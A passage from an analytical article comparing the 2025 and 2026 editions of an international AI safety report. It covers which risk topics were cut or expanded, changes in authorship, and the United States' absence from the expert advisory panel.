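The footnote on scope does not mention two of the dropped entries, the AI divide and market concentration. The list of key developments still covers uneven use of AI, but as a fact about adoption and no longer as a risk. According to the list, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

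Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government was about to host the next summit, wrote in his foreword that safety in the Global South depends on inclusion and on fair access to computing power and data. He also credited the edition with reviewing the "concentration of power", though its contents list has no heading for that topic.

### Who gained

Critics concerned about catastrophic risk gained the most. Loss of control is now the longest risk section, at about eight pages out of 52. In 2025 it had ten out of 96, one fewer than the environment. The report still covers all four subjects that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess. Some critics wanted it to mark some risks as far worse than others. It still does not, although its definition of emerging risks comes closer than before by noting that the uncertain ones "could be severe if they materialise".

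The 2026 Report dropped the entry on bias, which critics concerned with present harms had argued about most. Their objection that "malfunction" was the wrong name for discrimination therefore no longer applies. The chapter on capabilities still touches on the subject, as it lists weaker performance in less common languages among the shortcomings of current systems.

These critics did get the entry on human autonomy. It covers people using ordinary products now, and reports early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and that a small share of people who use AI companions become lonelier and see less of other people. Alondra Nelson had included the loss of personal autonomy among the harms she thought needed more attention. The summary also mentions non-consensual intimate imagery, which mainly harms women.

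Like the list of risks, the writing group shifted away from harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji, Emma Strubell and Chinasa Okolo, all known for work on such harms, wrote for the 2025 Report but are not in the 2026 writing group. Sayash Kapoor remained a writer, and Arvind Narayanan and Nelson remained senior advisers. Bengio may have needed fewer specialists on bias and energy after cutting those subjects, or the subjects may have had fewer defenders after the specialists left. The published record does not show which came first.

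The 2026 Report made a small change to the evidence dilemma that partly answers sceptics, who had complained that the passage made acting too early seem to have almost no downside. In the 2025 Report, the risk of acting early was that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 introduction warns of "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and the summary warns of "entrenching" ineffective ones.

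The new summary gives less space to disagreement among experts. It no longer mentions the three camps on loss of control, and the only experts it describes as disagreeing about a risk are economists, who differ on jobs. The contributors said in 2025 that they disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", while the 2026 introduction says they "differ on some points". The 2026 Report also replaces some of the vagueness about the future of AI with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, and with four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to faster progress. Readers can now see what would have to happen for each outcome, such as a shortage of data or energy, or AI that speeds up AI research.

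### The panel without the United States

The 2025 Report's Expert Advisory Panel had members from 30 countries. The panel list in the 2026 Report has 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is the one missing. China, India, the UK and the Gulf states that had taken part before are still on the list.

The change is easy to overlook because the new edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if the organisations are counted along with the countries. The word "including" before the list also leaves open whether the list is complete. The Singapore document of July 2026, which Bengio and a lead writer of the 2026 Report both worked on, mostly settles the matter by describing the report as backed by 29 national governments. Its 2025 predecessor gave the number as 33, apparently counting every seat on the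 panel as a state.

The two Key Updates still gave the number as 30. Either the United States left during the last weeks of drafting, or the secretariat had not yet corrected the description. Bengio's foreword, the two ministers' forewords and the note on the panel do not mention the United States' absence.

American policy offers a simpler explanation than an objection to the wording, though such an objection is possible. The United States had already refused to sign the Paris statement, which was about inclusion and sustainability, at a summit that gave little attention to catastrophe. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A government with that view might stay away from a panel of national nominees whatever the report called its subject. It would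 also have gained little from the narrower scope, although dropping bias and the environment brought the report closer to the Trump administration's priorities.

American researchers and companies stayed involved after their government withdrew. Academics from Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon wrote parts of the 2026 Report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts again. OpenAI, which had not reviewed the 2025 Report, joined them.
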